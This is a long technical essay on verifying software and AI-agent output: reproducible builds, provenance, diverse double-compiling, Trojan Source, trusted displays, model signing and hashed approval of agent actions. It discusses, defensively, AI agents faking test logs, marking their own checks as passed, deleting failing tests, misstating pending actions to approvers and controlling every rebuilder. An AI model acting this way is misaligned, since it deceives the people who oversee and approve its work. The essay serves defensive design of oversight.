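In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) told Debian developers that no one, including the people who build such programs, really knows how they correspond to their source. Two attacks made the problem famous. In 2020, investigators found that official updates from the company SolarWinds contained malicious code that was added during the build and was missing from the source its developers could review. In 2024, a developer found a backdoor in release archives of xz, a widely used compression tool. The archives did not match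 the project's public repository, and the mismatch arose before the build, when someone packed the source for release.

### Trusting the builder's statement

One answer is provenance, in which the build system signs a statement that it made this program from that commit. The verifier then has to decide how far to believe the build system. SLSA has three build levels for this:

| Build level | What it adds | What it stops |
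|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists and names the program's hash | Someone alters the program afterwards and reuses the old provenance |
| 2 | The platform itself generates and signs the provenance | Someone edits the provenance to name a different source |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | One build tampers with another, or steals the key |

Level 3 matters most when an AI agent writes the source. A source tree usually contains its own build scripts, so the platform runs the agent's code. At Level 3, that code can't reach the signing key or leave a poisoned file in a shared cache for a later build to use.

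Every SLSA level still requires trust in the platform's administrators, as a forge does. An attacker who controls the whole platform, as in the SolarWinds case, could sign provenance that names the reviewed commit and attach it to a different program. SLSA's higher levels are meant to make this harder, which is a weaker guarantee than making it detectable.

Two recent research designs try to make the statement harder to fake. Kettle, which Lamb (2026) describes in a draft of the Reproducible Builds project's monthly report, runs the build inside a protected virtual machine. The processor signs a report containing the hash of the provenance, so the verifier relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the server operator. In the second design, which Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February, Ron and Monperrus run the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. It outputs the program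 and a mathematical proof that this compiler produced it from this source. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the build, though generating one generally takes far more computing than running the compiler normally.

### Building it again

The other answer is to repeat the build somewhere else and compare hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible. By the definition Levsen uses, that means anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the output. If a rebuilder compiles T1 and gets the published program, the original build system can't have added anything, unless something affected the rebuild in the same way.

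An ordinary build often fails this test for harmless reasons. Levsen's list of common causes consists of timestamps, repeated six times, then build paths, then "all the rest". Some typical cases are:

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A manual page includes the date of the build | Give all tools one fixed date, usually that of the last source change |
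| File order | Two disks list the same folder in a different order, and the build packs the files in that order | Sort the names first |
| Build path | Debugging data includes the folder where the build ran | Use the same folder everywhere, or remove the path |
| Parallel work | Several jobs finish in a different order each time | Sort the results, or run the jobs one at a time |
| Hardware | The build adapts to the processor | Record which hardware it needs |

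Many tools take the date for timestamps from a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. Differences between build machines are harder to handle. *SUSE r-b* (Wiedemann, 2025) gives three examples from the Linux company SUSE: colord reproduces only on a processor with AVX2 instructions, OpenJDK 21 needs a virtual machine with four cores, and memcached has to be built before the year 2038.

Debian's rebuilding service, reproduce.debian.net, works like this:

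1. When an official Debian machine compiles a package, it writes a `.buildinfo` file that records the environment, including the exact versions of the tools it used.
2. A server program called rebuilderd finds the published package and starts a rebuild from that record.
3. Other tools recreate the old environment, in which the server compiles the source again.
4. The server compares the result with the published package, bit for bit.

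When the two differ, developers can use diffoscope to find out why. It compares files according to their type, unpacks nested archives and translates compiled code into readable text, so developers can trace a hash mismatch to, say, a date on line 3 of a manual page. It doesn't always reveal the cause. In some Debian packages, the only visible difference is an identifier derived from the program's contents, while the underlying difference is probably in a separate debugging package that the automatic comparison leaves out.

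Debian also runs an older service that deliberately varies the build conditions to expose weaknesses. One tool for these tests is disorderfs, a file system that shuffles the order of files. The tests help developers fix their packages, but they compare two test builds and do not check the package that users download. Lamb points out that only rebuilding the official package can show whether somebody compromised the official build system.

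Rebuilding also depends on using the right source. If a distribution had compiled xz from the altered release archive, every rebuilder using that archive would have got the same bad program and reported success. Someone has to match the archive with the repository where people reviewed the code, which can be difficult. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in July on VCAligner, a tool that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested on 2,984 Python packages. Matching archives to commits by version tag appeared to work for 85% of them. For the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits. VCAligner matched the files' contents instead, which cut the total to under 65,000.

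### How many packages reproduce

Linux distributions have come a long way. These are their own recent figures:

| Distribution | Date | Reproducible | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 14 ("forky"), in development | May 2026 | 97.2% on ordinary 64-bit PCs | Debian blocks new packages that fail and old ones that get worse |
| Debian 13 ("trixie"), stable | May 2026 | 95.6% on the same PCs | Released before the rule |
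| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 | July 2025 | 99.5% of 3,319 source packages | A special package blocks their installation |
| Fedora 44 | Accepted plan, as of March 2026 | About 90% from changes to the build system alone; the goal is at least 99% | Fedora files bugs |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the projects count packages differently and SUSE documents special build conditions for some of its own.

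Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced on 10 May that "Debian must ship reproducible packages" and that the software which moves packages towards the next release had begun enforcing this rule the day before. However, Gevers explained in a follow-up that maintainers can request exceptions, and according to Levsen's slides, Debian doesn't yet remove existing packages that have never been reproducible. Levsen suggested aiming for no such packages in the release after next.

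Security updates for Debian 13 do worse than the rest, at 82.7% reproducible. That figure is based on only 15 source packages, but these are the updates that administrators install in the greatest hurry. A typical computer has few packages that are not reproducible. Levsen's example machine had 60 out of 2,268, and Debian has a tool that counts them on any system.

Fedora proposed its change for version 43 and then moved it to 44. The project describes reproducibility as an expectation for packagers, so a failure leads to a bug report, not a blocked package. SUSE made reproducibility an official product goal in 2025, after Wiedemann had worked on it part-time for years. SUSE had not yet decided how to handle programs signed for secure boot. A signature inside the file changes the file's hash, and a rebuilder can't recreate the signature without the company's key.

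Outside the distributions, most software an AI agent is likely to use does much worse. In the July report, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced byte-for-byte copies in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) notes that PyPI still has no defined way to perform a reproducible build, but thinks one could work without any effort from package uploaders. Its record of the tools used would also show which packages were built with a tool known to be compromised, even if nobody managed an exact rebuild.

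Container images may be the hardest case for reproducible builds. The February report summarises Solarin's study of 2,000 GitHub projects that had instructions for building a container image. Only 56% produced an image. Of those, 2.7% were reproducible without changes. Changing the build infrastructure made some others reproducible, but 78.7% still failed.

Dietrich, Sun and colleagues offer a way around this for Python. Their tool removes differences that its rules class as irrelevant before comparing two packages, which raised the share of acceptable rebuilds to 60.2% and 78.9% where the source was equivalent. That helps greatly in searching for malware. But an approval tied to a hash needs exact equality, and with this tool the verifier has to trust the rules. A clever author might look for a harmful change that the tool would remove before the comparison.

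A build that was once reproducible may not stay that way. F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, checks apps for reproducibility when it publishes them. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions that had passed. They could build 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% passed again overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A team that may need to check an old approval should therefore store the tools and dependencies along with the source.

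### Three rebuilders, and one administrator

A rebuild convinces only people who trust whoever ran it. Levsen, who helps run Debian's rebuild service, asked the audience to set up more rebuilders: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

Suppose Bob's servers accept a program only if at least two of three rebuilders confirm its hash. Each rebuilder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and a corrupt one confirms whatever an attacker wants. The chance that the attacker has a majority is:

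```
exactly two corrupt:   3 × 0.05² × 0.95  =  0.007125
all three corrupt:     0.05³             =  0.000125
at least two corrupt:                       0.00725
```

That is about 1 in 138, compared with 1 in 20 for a single rebuilder. Bob could require all three to agree, which would lower the risk to 1 in 8,000. But any one corrupt rebuilder could then block every release, and the chance of having at least one is about 14%.

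This protection depends on the rebuilders being independent. If one AI system administers all three, it can install software on each of them and change what they report. Anyone who corrupts that system controls all three votes, so with the same 5% chance of corruption, the risk rises from 0.00725 back to 0.05. Adding more rebuilders under the same administrator wouldn't lower it. Even without bad intentions, the system could install a mistaken update that makes every rebuilder skip the same check. The arrangement is worst when the same AI system also wrote T1, because it is then checking its own work.

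Smaller overlaps also raise the risk. If three separate operators share a 1% chance of a common failure, such as a flaw in software they all use, the risk rises from 0.00725 to about 0.017 (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725). This is a realistic concern because the rebuilders for Debian, Arch Linux and Fedora all run rebuilderd. Three operators who each let a copy of the same AI model run their servers would face a similar risk, since the copies might all follow the same misleading instruction.

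There aren't many rebuilders yet. In May 2026, Levsen counted about five for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. A participant in the Fedora Project's *F43 Change Proposal* noted that much of the work ran on an Amazon cloud account sponsored by Meta. The participant added that several independently managed rebuilders are useful for confirming that they get the same result. Comparing such results through public logs is still future work for Debian.

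Honest rebuilders can also disagree. Lamb reports that one Arch Linux rebuilder confirmed the search tool grep while another did not. The build downloads translations from a remote server, and these had presumably changed between the two attempts. The person who found this suggested periodically rebuilding packages that had already passed. A two-out-of-three rule needs a plan for such disagreements, or administrators may get used to overriding it.

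### When every rebuilder uses the same compiler

Even independent rebuilders usually run the same compiler, because a reproducible build requires the same tools. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed that a corrupt compiler can add hidden code to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. If developers review the compiler's source, find it clean and recompile it with the corrupt compiler, the new compiler will still be corrupt. Every rebuilder who uses it gets the same bad program, so all the hashes match.

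David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a dissertation in 2009. The method, diverse double-compiling, tests a compiler with the help of a second, unrelated one. Call the suspect compiler X and the second compiler Y:

```
step 1:   compile the source of X with Y    ->  X1
step 2:   compile the source of X with X1   ->  X2
step 3:   compare X2 with X, bit for bit
```

X1 should behave like X because both come from the same source, though their machine instructions will differ because different compilers produced them. When X1 compiles that source, its output, X2, should therefore be exactly what X would produce if X had no hidden code. If X was originally made by compiling its own source with itself, X2 and X must then be identical. Any code in X that isn't in its source would make them differ.

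The result depends on several assumptions:

- Y doesn't insert the same hidden code. It may have other faults, and may even be corrupt in ways that don't affect X.
- Compiling the source of X is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.
- The tester has the exact source, libraries and settings that produced X.
- Y can compile the source of X at all, which is a problem for compilers written in an unusual dialect.
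- The computer and the comparison program used for the test are honest.

A match then shows that X corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read that source, because any harmful code written openly in it would appear in both versions. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since a stray timestamp alone can cause one.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, using Intel's compiler as Y. The practical difficulty is finding a suitable Y. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which the February report mentions, proposes the POSIX shell, the simple command language found on almost every Unix-like system. Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, can build itself and a small C compiler, TCC, from readable source with any such shell. Many people have written shells independently over the decades, so corrupting all of them in the same way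 would be very hard.

Few teams go this far. In *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, a podcast episode about verifiable computing, Bressers (2026) describes bootstrapping, or getting a first trustworthy compiler, as a set of challenges that almost nobody thinks about anymore. Skipping this work seems reasonable for most teams, because an attacker has easier routes. It becomes less reasonable if the same AI agent maintains both X and Y, since the method relies on the two having nothing in common.

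### Checking before the program starts

Provenance records and rebuilds help only if someone compares them with the program that arrives. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect a compromised repository adding malicious code to legitimate packages. Fewer than half used lock files that checked for tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded.

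Companies that run their software in containers can enforce approval at deployment. On Kubernetes, an admission controller inspects each request to start a container and can refuse it. Since someone can point a tag at a different image between the check and the start, a well-designed policy admits images only by digest and checks for signed statements about that digest. If Alice's approval led to an image with one digest and the request specifies another, the controller refuses the request. The digest doesn't cover the settings with which the container starts, so those need a separate check.

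Google has enforced a stricter version internally for years. Its cluster manager, Borg, starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to Google Cloud. Google (2019) described the path that code has to take to get there:

1. Someone reviews and approves a change before it enters Google's central source repository.
2. The central build system compiles the code in a secure sandbox and records the package's origin.
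3. The job goes to Borg under its own identity, which has a policy attached.
4. Binary Authorization for Borg checks the package and rejects it if the record of origin is missing, if the package skipped part of the process or if it doesn't match the policy for that identity.

Google's system connects human review with the running program more completely than most published systems do. Because it relies on provenance, it depends on the central build system, which Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes as isolated from the employees who start the builds. According to the same document, when Google imports outside code, it checks that the change is appropriate, such as whether it is the latest version, but it often lacks the same review controls for each change the external developers made.

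A policy can also require several kinds of evidence. Google Cloud's example requires a build in the central pipeline, a pass from a vulnerability scanner and a signature from the testing team, so an attacker who takes over the scanner still has to get past the other two. As with the three rebuilders, this protection is lost if one AI agent operates the pipeline and the scanner and can also sign for the testers, because that agent can then meet all three requirements alone.

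### Model weights

Approving an AI model often means approving a set of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Nobody can review them the way Alice reviewed T1. Google (2025) calls them "an uninspectable collection", and people approve a model based on how it performed in tests. The team that trains a model is often not the one that deploys it, as OpenSSF notes, so several parties may handle the weights after the tests.

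OpenSSF's Model Signing specification lets recipients check that a model's files arrived unchanged. The signer's software computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. According to OpenSSF, one signature can cover the weights, the configuration, the datasets and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces for the model). This is useful because a changed configuration or tokenizer can alter a model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

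The software is ready for use. OpenSSF launched version 1.0 in 2025, and the library has since reached at least version 1.1.1. Signers can use Sigstore, ordinary keys or certificates, and OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* also supports keys held on hardware devices. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format.

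Converting a model to a smaller number format, which many operators do to save memory, changes the files and therefore the hashes. The converted model needs a new signature and, strictly speaking, new tests, since the approved test results came from different weights.

The signature identifies the approved weights but doesn't show how they were produced. A signer can list the training data in the manifest, and the hash will fix which data the signer listed, but others must still trust the signer that the weights came from that data. A rebuilder could test such a claim about a program, but testing one about a large model would mean repeating the training, which can cost many millions of dollars and requires data that companies seldom publish.

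Even with the money and the data, a rebuilder would probably get a different result. Computers round each result, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training spreads enormous numbers of additions over many chips, which may finish in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow as training continues. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but a rebuilder would then also need closely matching hardware and software. For most large models, an approval can therefore tie the tested weights to the deployed weights, but not to the data and code that produced them.

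## Whether the reviewer saw what was hashed

Alice could read T1, unlike a set of model weights, but she read it as text on a screen. A program produced that text (the rendering) from the stored data, while her approval record identifies the data itself. If the rendering was misleading, her signature is still valid and every later hash still matches, but the machines run something she never saw.

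### What you see is what you sign

People who design digital signatures have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s. They call the requirement "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS), the subject of Landrock and Pedersen's 1998 article *WYSIWYS?*.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, argue that the phrase is wrong as it stands, because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. They make two demands instead. The part of the system that signs and the part that displays must receive exactly the same bits. A later reader's system must also show something with the same meaning as what the signer saw:

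```
F_S(doc)  ≡  F_V(doc)

doc    the bits of the document
F_S    everything the signer's system does to display them
F_V    everything the verifier's system does to display them
≡      has the same meaning as
```

This has to be true for any verifier, on any computer, at any time after the signing. The two displays don't have to look identical. A faxed order is still valid if the copy is worse than the original, as long as the copy is complete and unambiguous.

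Content hashes help with the first demand, since Alice's software can check that the files it displays have the hash she is about to approve. The second demand is harder to meet for code than for a contract, because Alice has to understand T1 the same way the compiler does, and the compiler ignores fonts and layout and interprets the text by its own rules.

How a document appears to the reviewer also depends on display instructions. For XML, a structured text format, these can be kept in files called stylesheets. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy XML display that uses signed stylesheets. Approval records for code are less thorough. A gittuf approval, for example, has no field for the software that displayed the code.

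### Three kinds of evidence

A reviewer usually sees more than the code. A pull request page may also show test results, scanner reports and the agent's explanation of its work, some of which can be checked more fully than others.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Can someone recompute it from the artifact's hash? | What hashing the evidence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artifact as rendered: diffs, file views, images | Display software on the forge or the reviewer's computer | Yes, by fetching the data and rendering it again | Little, because the artifact's hash already fixes the data |
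| Results derived from it: tests, scans, logs | Whoever controls the machine that ran the tools | Often, by running the same tools on the same tree, though this makes a new log and doesn't confirm the old one | Makes later changes to the result detectable |
| The author's account: descriptions, summaries, replies to comments | The AI agent | No | Fixes the wording, so the agent can't change it unnoticed |

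A valid hash does not show that a log is accurate. An agent could attach a log listing 240 passed tests when no test ever ran, and the log's hash would still be valid. A signature adds only the identity of the signing key.

Repeating the tests is more informative, but the results can differ for harmless reasons. Some tests fail at random, and others call an outside service that may have changed. A scanner that downloads a new list of known vulnerabilities every day may flag code that it passed the day before. Reproducing a result therefore requires the same versions of the tools and their data, as well as the same tree.

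Alice can check some of the agent's account against the diff, such as a statement that the change renames one function in three files, but not a statement that the agent considered and rejected another approach. The account is still useful because it helps her find what to look at, but the agent writes all of it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of agents that misstated a pending action to the people approving it. Alice should therefore base her approval on the code and use the account as a guide to it.

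### Text that looks different to a compiler

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that certain invisible formatting characters can make source code look different to a reviewer than to a compiler. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes these characters so that a page can mix English with right-to-left languages such as Arabic or Hebrew. They can mislead a reviewer even in plain text, which has long seemed the safest format to sign because it contains no macros or scripts that could change its appearance.

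The examples worked in 12 programming languages, including C, Java and Python. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket displayed the misleading version in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Hashing does not prevent this, because the invisible characters are part of the file and the hash of T1 covers them.

Boucher and Anderson consider the compiler the best place for a defence. The simplest rule bans all direction-changing characters from source code. A programmer who needs one in a message can write a visible escape code instead. A less strict rule bans these characters only when a comment or quoted string changes the direction of text and doesn't change it back before it ends, because otherwise they can't distort the code outside it.

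The paper argues that compilers should look for suspicious text, although some people objected that this is a job for separate checking tools. It points out that most C compilers already warn about one notoriously unsafe function. A compiler check that is on by default also protects people who have never heard of the problem. For languages without such a check, the paper recommends that build systems search for the characters and stop if they find any, and that forges and editors make them visible.

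Boucher and Anderson contacted 19 software suppliers, starting in July 2021, and set a 99-day period before publication. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. These are some of the responses they list:

| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Shows a warning banner and the numerical codes of the characters |
| Bitbucket | Shows the numerical codes |
| GitLab, Visual Studio Code | Mark these characters and also possible look-alike letters from other alphabets |
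| Rust compiler | Reports an error |
| GCC, a C compiler | Gives a warning by default |
| Clang, another C compiler | Leaves the check to a companion tool, to keep the compiler fast |
| Java | Its team considered this a matter for code editors |

Someone who reviews a Java program therefore depends more on the forge and the editor than someone who reviews Rust.

A warning is useful only if people see it rarely. GitHub searched more than a billion public commits from 2021 for direction changes that were never reversed, and found them in 7,444, or fewer than 1 in 130,000. Of these results, 98.8% were false positives, and the researchers suspect that careless developer tools caused most of them. The warning will usually be a false alarm, but reviewers will see it so rarely that investigating every case takes very little effort.

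GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) advises reviewers to open the file in an editor that reveals hidden characters. It also says people can ignore the warning if they used the characters intentionally and correctly. This exception is of little use when an AI agent wrote the file, because the reviewer doesn't know what the agent intended.

GitHub announced a warning for hidden Unicode text in general in May 2025 (GitHub, 2025). According to the announcement, such text can make code appear one way and be interpreted another way, "especially by AI". Where agents read the same files as people, an agent might act on text that never appeared on Alice's screen.

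### Reviewing from a separate copy

Alice can go further than opening one file in another editor. She can fetch the proposed commit to her own computer by its hash and let her own software produce the diff:

```
git fetch origin <hash of the proposed commit>
git diff <hash of C0> <hash of the proposed commit>
```

Because she asks for a hash, the forge can't substitute other files unnoticed, although this check is weaker in projects that still use SHA-1. If someone pushes a change during her review, her screen could still show T1 while the forge has T2 when she clicks "Approve". Her approval therefore has to identify the version she read, as a gittuf approval does.

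With her own copy, Alice no longer has to trust the forge's display. She can also read the unchanged code around an edit, which a diff mostly leaves out. But she now has to trust her own computer. If the agent works there with her permissions, it may be able to change her editor or its settings. Git also reads some display settings from a file in the project, which the agent can edit, so she should check whether the proposed change affects that file. She should also read the code before building or testing it, because both can run the agent's code on the computer where she keeps her signing key.

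For files that make no sense as text, SLSA suggests that the forge render images, and that it verify and display the provenance of compiled programs. Provenance shows a reviewer where a compiled program came from, but not what it does.

Few reviewers will fetch a separate copy for every small change. Fetching one makes the most sense for sensitive parts of a project or when the forge shows a warning.

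### Where test results come from

A test report from the agent's own workspace doesn't prove that the tests passed, so projects usually rerun them on a separate service that the agent can't write to. If an organisation claims to test every revision before accepting it into main, SLSA requires it to enforce this through the forge, not just through a policy document.

GitHub uses status checks to connect tests to merges. A testing service marks a particular commit as passed or failed, and GitHub blocks the merge until all required checks have passed. Because each mark applies to one commit, a pass for the commit that holds T1 doesn't carry over to the one that holds T2.

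By default, the mark is weak evidence of who ran the tests. According to GitHub, any person or integration with write permission can set the state of any status check in the repository. An agent with that permission could therefore mark its own work as passed. To prevent this, a project can name one GitHub App as the expected source of a check. The app needs permission to write statuses, and it must have submitted a check recently. If anyone else sets the status, GitHub blocks the merge. Without this option, reviewers have to check the merge box themselves to see who set each status.

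Any project that gives an agent write permission should probably turn this option on. It establishes which app reported the result, but the tests are usually in the source tree. An agent that changes a program often has good reason to change its tests too, and if the agent removes a failing test, the trusted app will correctly report that all the remaining ones passed. A reviewer therefore has to read changes to the tests as carefully as changes to the program. GitHub can help by requiring approval from a particular team whenever a pull request changes files that match a given pattern.

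Other rules cover scanners and test coverage:

- The rule for code scanning blocks a merge if a required tool has found a sufficiently serious problem. It also blocks the merge if the tool is still running or nobody has set it up, so a missing scan doesn't count as a clean one.
- The rule for code quality also blocks a merge if the analysis fails for any reason, such as an exhausted budget for computing time.
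- A rule in public preview sets a minimum for code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and a limit on how far it may drop. It can catch deleted tests, but it is less likely to catch weak ones, since a test can run a line of code without checking the result.

### Displays that other software can't change

An attacker who controls Alice's computer can change what any ordinary program shows her. A trusted display is meant to prevent this by reserving a screen, or control of a screen, for a small protected program.

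Android Protected Confirmation does this on phones. The program that draws the message runs in the trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the system can't change. According to Android's *Protected Confirmation*, it can confirm the user's approval with high confidence even if an attacker has compromised Android or its kernel. For a payment, the process works like this:

1. The banking app creates a signing key that works only after a trusted confirmation. The bank receives the public key and a certificate that shows this restriction.
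2. For each payment, the bank sends a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The app passes the number to the protected program with a short text, such as "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?"
4. The protected program displays the text. It ignores all input for at least one second, which gives the user time to react to an unexpected message, and nothing may cover the message, according to Android's *Protected confirmation implementation*.
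5. If the user agrees, the app uses the key to sign the text and the number. The bank checks the signature and both values before it pays.

The user confirms only the text, but the signed message can also contain other data, and Android warns the recipient never to assume that this data matches the text. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the recipient generate the expected text with the same code as the phone and compare it with the text in the message.

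This works better for payments than for code. Android's instructions for manufacturers limit the whole message, including any data that doesn't appear on the screen, to 6,144 bytes, and many diffs are longer. The text could give the hash of T1 instead, but then Alice would see exactly what she signed without learning anything about the code.

The feature's future is uncertain. Android's developers once marked it as deprecated because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain, since manufacturers couldn't share one version of the protected display code. They later reversed this, and Bires's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". The reference documentation from February 2026 has no deprecation notice, but it warns that the feature needs special hardware and may not be available. The reversal didn't dispute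 the original reasons for deprecation, so a new project should be careful about relying on the feature.

Cryptocurrency owners use trusted displays too. A hardware wallet is a separate device that stores the owner's keys, and many models have a small screen that can easily show the amount and recipient of a simple payment. More complicated transactions call programs on a blockchain, and wallets have often shown these only as long hexadecimal strings. Approving such a string is known as blind signing.

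*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 after altering what its signers saw when they approved a transaction. Bybit required at least three signatures, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers didn't verify the full details on their hardware device. Requiring more signatures adds little protection if all the signers rely on the same misleading screen.

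Wallet makers want to replace blind signing with readable descriptions. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, introduced Clear Signing in 2023 and later turned it into a standard, ERC-7730. The standard defines a file that wallets use to describe a certain kind of transaction. On 12 May 2026, Ledger handed responsibility for the standard to the Ethereum Foundation, and Bruikman (2026) announced the open standard's launch in *Clear Signing*.

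The description file needs checking too, because a wrong file could make a harmful transaction look harmless. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* explains that anyone can submit a file and independent reviewers can attest to its accuracy. Each wallet then decides which sources to trust. Like Scheibelhofer's signed stylesheets, this protects the display instructions as well as the data. Trezor, MetaMask and several other companies support the project, but a wallet can describe a transaction this way only if somebody has written a file for it.

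There is little direct evidence of how much trusted displays help. When Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers, a display made by trusted code raised the detection rate from 0.30 to 0.98, though the models also refused 16% of harmless near misses. The study included no human reviewers, and the benefit for them could be smaller because a tired person may not process every word of a short message as a language model does.

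### Does an independent display only move the trust?

One objection is that Alice still has to trust a program. She now relies on her editor, the protected program on her phone or the people who checked a description file, instead of the forge's diff. Ken Thompson's corrupt compiler is the classic example of how such trust can fail. As Wheeler notes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson also subverted the disassembler, which an investigator would use to look for the hidden code.

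But it matters who can change the program that Alice trusts. If she keeps her review computer separate from the agent that wrote T1, the agent can't change the diff program there. That program also stays much the same between reviews, so experts can examine it once and many reviewers can then use it for thousands of changes.

With a second program, a reviewer can also catch a corrupt viewer by comparing its output with that of an uncorrupted one, as in Wheeler's test for compilers. Because the hash fixes the data, someone could repeat the comparison years later with software that didn't exist when Alice gave her approval.

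Viewing the artifact in a second program doesn't help if both programs have the same fault. In Boucher and Anderson's tests, three competing forges and several unrelated editors displayed the same misleading text because they all applied Unicode's rules for text direction. A second forge would not have helped a reviewer, but the editor vim would have, at least on macOS and Ubuntu, because it showed the codes of the hidden characters.

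A later comparison also can't establish what Alice saw. If T1 turns out to be harmful, an investigator can recover the exact code but may be unable to tell whether the forge showed Alice something else or she overlooked the problem.

A harder problem is code that every program displays correctly but people misunderstand. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Wheeler calls this "maliciously misleading code" and acknowledges that a perfect match between source and program doesn't rule it out. Some examples imitate common mistakes, such as using `=` in C to compare two values, when `=` changes a value and `==` compares them. Trained reviewers can spot these, and tools can highlight or forbid the confusing constructs.

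For other cases, Wheeler suggests that developers could build scanners without releasing them, presumably so that attackers can't test their code against them in advance. The idea is more attractive when the author is an AI agent, because the agent could run every public scanner on its own work before submitting it. But outsiders couldn't inspect an unreleased scanner, so Alice would have to trust its developers.

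## Approving an agent's action before it runs

Much of what an AI agent does never becomes part of a source tree. If Bob tells an agent to merge a branch, pay an invoice or publish a record, the action that needs approval is a single request to another system. Git doesn't hash such a request, so other software has to write it down in full before anyone can approve it.

*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, contrasts two ways of handing a task to an agent. In the first, the agent gets a goal, such as "fix grades and notify everyone", along with the credentials to do it, and works out the recipients and values as it goes. According to the slides, approving a goal doesn't approve every reasonable way to reach it. In the second, the agent first prepares an "intent", a record of exactly what it will do, to what and under which conditions, and a person then approves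 the hash of that record.

### One standard form

Programs often write such records in JSON, a text format for named values. The same record can take many forms:

```
{"currency": "USD", "total": 5400}
{"total":5.4e3,"currency":"USD"}
```

Both lines describe a total of $54.00, in cents, but they have different hashes. If one program hashes the first line and another hashes the second, a valid approval will fail.

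Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define one form for each record. Software removes optional spaces, sorts the names and writes numbers the way JavaScript does. Both lines above become:

```
{"currency":"USD","total":5400}
```

The scheme accepts only a restricted kind of JSON that forbids repeated names. Otherwise a record could contain two totals, and the approver's software might read one while the bank's software read the other. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* is not a candidate for any level of Internet Standard, but payment protocols use it.

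The hash depends on how the values are written, even when their meaning is the same. The scheme keeps lists in their original order, so the same 120 grades in a different order get a different hash. A time written as 17:40 in Texas also gets a different hash from the same moment written as 22:40 UTC. When such a mismatch occurs, someone has to approve the action again. A scheme that ignored more differences would be riskier because it might give two different actions the same hash, much as two patches that differ only in indentation can have the same patch ID.

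Only some signed messages need RFC 8785. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for online shopping through agents, signs ordinary requests as raw bytes because the recipient checks them immediately. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires RFC 8785 for signed purchase approvals because they pass through several companies whose software may rewrite the JSON, and someone may need to check them months later.

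### Target, expiry and single use

Merging the same commit twice normally changes nothing the second time. Paying an invoice twice costs twice as much, and both payments can have the same hash. An approval of an action therefore needs more than the hash. The example in the slides has five fields:

```
intent_sha256   hash of the exact action
approver        the logged-in person who approved it
issued_at       time of approval
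expires_at      15 minutes later
nonce           a random value that works only once
```

The target is part of the action, so the hash covers it. One intent in the slides names a course, a quiz and a student, so nobody can use the approval for a different course. Before acting, the program checks the time, compares the hashes and marks the nonce as used. If any step fails, it does not act.

The expiry limits how much can change between the decision and the action, but much can still change in 15 minutes, so the program also rechecks the conditions that the person relied on. For a makeup quiz, it checks conditions that include whether the student has started it and whether anyone has published it.

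### One changed score out of 120

The slides end with an exercise. An agent is ready to publish grades for 120 students. It has a course ID, an assignment ID, a hash of the roster, a hash of the score file, the student count and a proposed expiry. After the instructor approves, one score changes. Students have to decide what the approval covers and what the program must recheck. The lecture's own rules give this answer:

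| What the approval binds | Recheck just before publishing | After one score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Course and assignment IDs | Is this still the target? | Passes |
| Roster hash | Hash the current roster again | Passes |
| Student count, 120 | Count the actual recipients | Passes |
| Score-file hash | Hash the file that the program is about to publish | Fails |
| Approver, expiry and nonce | Is the approval genuine, current and unused? | Passes |

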